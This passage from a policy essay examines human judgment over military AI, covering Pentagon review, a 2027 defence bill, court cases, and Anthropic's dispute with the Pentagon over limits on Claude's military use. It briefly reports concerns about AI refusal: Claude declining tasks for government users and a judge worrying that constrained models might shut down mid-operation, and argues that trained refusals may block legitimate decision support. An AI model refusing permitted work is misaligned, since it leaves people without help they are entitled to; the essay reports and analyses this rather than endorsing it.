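The Pentagon's own reviewers are best placed to apply these tests. They can read the logs, plant errors and order a weapon out of service. The senior review already requires a demonstration that a weapon allows appropriate judgment, and officials could define success as catching a set share of planted errors. But the reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon and are waiting for a rewritten directive, and the department's leaders can waive the review.

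An independent tester inside the department would reduce this conflict of interest. The Pentagon has one, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Arms Control Association reports that this year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

### Congress and the 2027 defence bill

Congress can put requirements into law, withhold money and make officials testify. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 that would do some of this for autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association describes the main provisions:

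- Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".
- Operators must be able to supervise a system, receive adequate data about what it is doing, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control through a fail-safe.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
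- The directive's senior review becomes law, with added criteria for testing.
- The Pentagon must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- Nobody may use AI or autonomy for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

The Pentagon would also have to report incidents and share details of its safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS. A separate section would require the department to assess whether using AI erodes essential military skills. Reviewers who can no longer do a task themselves will struggle to notice when a machine does it badly.

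The bill would improve on the directive in one respect, because the department's leaders couldn't rewrite or waive it. But it leaves "appropriate" nearly as open to interpretation as before. The records would show how the machine chose a target, which would have been useful after Minab, but none of these provisions requires anyone to log how long the reviewer looked or what else was on the screen. The repository might be the most useful part. A near miss often means a person caught a mistake, so a good record of both near misses and failures would give a rough idea of how many mistakes people catch.

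The nuclear clause would turn a promise much like the one Biden and Xi made in Lima into binding American law. Like that promise, it wouldn't cover software that filters warnings. It would still allow AI to select targets for nuclear weapons, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban.

None of this is law yet. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing from 17 November, reports that the House passed its own version 216 to 212 in July. That version mostly requires the Pentagon to update its directive and gives it more discretion over how. A Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46, and the bill hasn't advanced since. Committee leaders were still negotiating a compromise after Thanksgiving, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

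Both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish them by 3 January 2027. The human judgment provisions could well return, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Jack Reed, who co-wrote the text the committee adopted, is in line to chair it. Greenberg Traurig also reports that Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, has promised more public testimony from senior officials. Members of Congress still learn mostly what the Pentagon tells them, so their power depends on requesting the right records. Planted-error results would be a good request because they reveal a lot about the reviewers and almost nothing an enemy could use.

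### Courts

Article 22 has some force because the people affected can go to court. A rejected loan applicant brought the SCHUFA case, and drivers who had lost their accounts brought the Amsterdam case. People attacked with American weapons have had much less success in court.

Families of passengers killed by the Vincennes sued the United States and the companies that built its Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the law bars claims arising from the military's combatant activities in time of war. The court held that the manufacturers were protected too. In 2010, the appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998. The owners said the government had wrongly linked the factory to terrorism, but the judges held that courts can't second-guess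 the president's choice of a target.

Some of this caution is reasonable, since judges can't run a war. But it means an American court is unlikely ever to consider whether the officer who approved a strike had enough time or information. Courts do hear disputes over military contracts, and the most prominent recent litigation about fully autonomous weapons began as a contract dispute.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

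A company that supplies AI can put its own human judgment requirement into the contract. Anthropic did this with Claude, which American defence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare was stricter than the Pentagon's own policy, which allows autonomous weapons that pass review.

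In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out both sides' reasons from their emails and memos. Anthropic argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how serious a mistake could be. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the limits were based on knowledge of how these models fail, not on doubts about the military's expertise in running operations. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. The company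 also said that dropping the limits would erode its founding purpose.

The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command should set the limits on its weapons. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on 24 February that their concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo that the company could disable or alter the model during an operation and had asked for a role in approving operational decisions. He later said that Anthropic had told the department at a December meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits.

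Both sides had a point. A company knows its own model's weaknesses better than a customer does, and no one in the military benefits from an unreliable weapon. But voters can't remove a chief executive, and a commander can't reasonably call a supplier during a battle. However, "any lawful use" protects human judgment only as far as the law requires it, and American law currently requires very little.

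Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might sabotage its systems. He also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled mostly for the company. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had no evidence the company would sabotage anything. She also wrote that the department was still free to choose another supplier.

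On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause important operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

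The two courts also described Anthropic's power over the model differently. Lin found that the limits on military use were purely contractual, and that Anthropic couldn't access, change or switch off a model after delivering it. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training, and cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users. Lin had considered a similar refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security work.

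These findings can be reconciled, because a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests before delivering it, even with no control over it afterwards. Katsas worried about unexpected refusals, but Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

Training a model is a poor way to enforce human judgment. A request to rank 50 possible targets looks the same whether an officer will spend an hour on each or the list goes straight to a drone, and only someone who can see what happens to the list can tell which it is. The model may therefore block careful decision support by refusing, or help an autonomous weapon by complying.

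Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons are lawful or how much judgment a person must exercise over them. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

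### What other developers accepted

The Pentagon had alternatives, which limited what Anthropic could achieve by refusing. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use" for classified work shortly before the February deadline. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic.

OpenAI said its agreement contained the same two protections and published some of the wording, which allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said the models would run only on cloud servers, with its own safety software, and that this would keep them out of weapons that must work without a connection. Amodei told his staff that the arrangement was "safety theater".

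The technical limit may be more effective than the contractual one. A model that runs only in a data centre can't steer a drone that has lost its link, although it could still choose the drone's target before take-off. The contractual limit applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the 2023 directive doesn't require a person to control each engagement. If a new directive required less human judgment, the clause would also prohibit less, unless the contract ties it to the older text.
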